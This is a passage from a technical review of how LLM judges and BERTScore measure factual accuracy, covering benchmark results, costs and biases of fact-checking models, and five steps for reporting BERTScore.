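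*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) shows how much it matters to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't settle. GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, and a smaller model checked the claims. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. If the only labels had been "supported" and "unsupported", almost a third of the claims would have counted as unsupported, although the evidence contradicted very few of them.

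The judge still labeled too many claims as contradicted. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of its verdicts, 33 for each label. The person considered only 24 of the 99 claims contradicted, so at least 9 of the judge's 33 contradiction verdicts were wrong.

Numbers and compound claims need instructions too. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes these rules:

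- One contradicted part refutes a compound claim.
- A figure for another year doesn't by itself refute a claim about this year.
- Rounding and unit conversion aren't contradictions.

The last rule addresses a problem reported in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), where Llama 3.3 labelled claims false if they involved any rounding, until the researchers changed its prompt.

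### Accuracy, costs and biases

The best current checkers still make many mistakes. LLM-AggreFact is a benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, with human labels that show whether a document supports each claim. In November 2026, two systems had the highest balanced accuracy on it, about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes one of them, also called GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells. It combines the verdicts of two small commercial models (A and B) and a large general-purpose one (C).

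Similar accuracy can hide different errors, as their results on a sample of 2,992 claims show.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Model C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Every system in the table misses at least a fifth of the unsupported claims. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.759 that Ye and colleagues found for BERTScore, because the two benchmarks contain different texts.

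Checking sentence by sentence seems to help with long summaries that contain one wrong detail. On one news dataset, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for Model A. But it was also stricter with fair paraphrases, accepting 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for Model A.

Simple rules for checking numbers don't solve the problem either. Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore's number check caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. These are about 0.5% of the unsupported and supported claims respectively, so the check leaves balanced accuracy almost unchanged.

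*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a large model, GPT-6 Astra, with Jev, a small model that returns only a label and a probability, on 495 claims from the same benchmark. Their balanced accuracies were 73.8% and 73.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Checking 1,000 claims cost $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.048 with Jev.

Jev, the cheaper model, accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. But GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected 25 more supported claims than Jev, so which model is better depends on which mistake does more harm. Both models were instructed to treat missing and contradicted details alike, so these figures don't measure how well either model detects contradictions.

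According to do Rosario and Atef, LLM judges have several known biases. The order of two answers can affect a judge's choice, and judges tend to prefer long answers and text they wrote themselves. BERTScore F1 usually has the opposite length bias when references are short, so it may disagree with a judge because of length rather than facts. Using judges from different model families reduces the risk of self-preference but not the other biases.

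### Remaining uses of BERTScore

BERTScore is still useful for its original purpose of comparing translation systems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on translations into English from seven languages, with 4 to 16 systems per language. BERTScore's F1, computed with an NLI-trained encoder and extra weight for rare words, correlated with human ratings of the systems at 0.97 or higher for every language. BLEU's correlations were lower for every language, ranging from 0.86 to 0.98.

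BERTScore can also help find off-topic answers. Unrelated sentences scored far below reversals in LexFlip, but the separation between right and wrong questions was weaker in RECOM. If RECOM's scores follow normal distributions, that separation corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71 for BERTScore precision, compared with 0.92 for whole-text vectors.

Similarity can even help find contradictions, as long as another method makes the final decision. *CaseFacts* (2026), a study of legal claims, used a sentence encoder to select similar pairs and an LLM judge to check them. Most contradictions were among the most similar pairs, so the judge could skip the rest. BERTScore could also select pairs in small collections, but it would be slower because it compares every pair token by token.

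### How to report a BERTScore

Anyone who still reports BERTScore for answers that should be factually correct can make the result much easier to interpret with five steps:

1. **Name the settings.** Give the encoder, layer and software version, and state whether the scores are rescaled, whether rare words count for more, and where the software cuts off long texts. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) also asks for the input format, since that can change the score.
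2. **Report the random-pair floor.** Score each answer against the reference for a different question, with the same settings, and print the average next to the real result.
3. **Report lengths.** Give the average length of answers and references for each model, and show precision and recall as well as F1.
4. **Test reversals from the same data.** Take about 100 correct answers and write a reversed copy and a faithful paraphrase of each. Include wrong numbers and swapped names as well as negations. Report how often the paraphrase scores higher than the reversal. The program by Anschütz and colleagues can produce simple negations, but a person should check them, because it mishandles sentences such as "I have not yet been there".
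5. **Check a sample by hand.** Have people label a few hundred answers as right or wrong, with two people labelling some of them independently. Choose any cut-off on one part of the sample, then report on the rest how many wrong answers it accepts and how many right ones it rejects. If the second part has 100 wrong answers and the cut-off accepts 20 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%.
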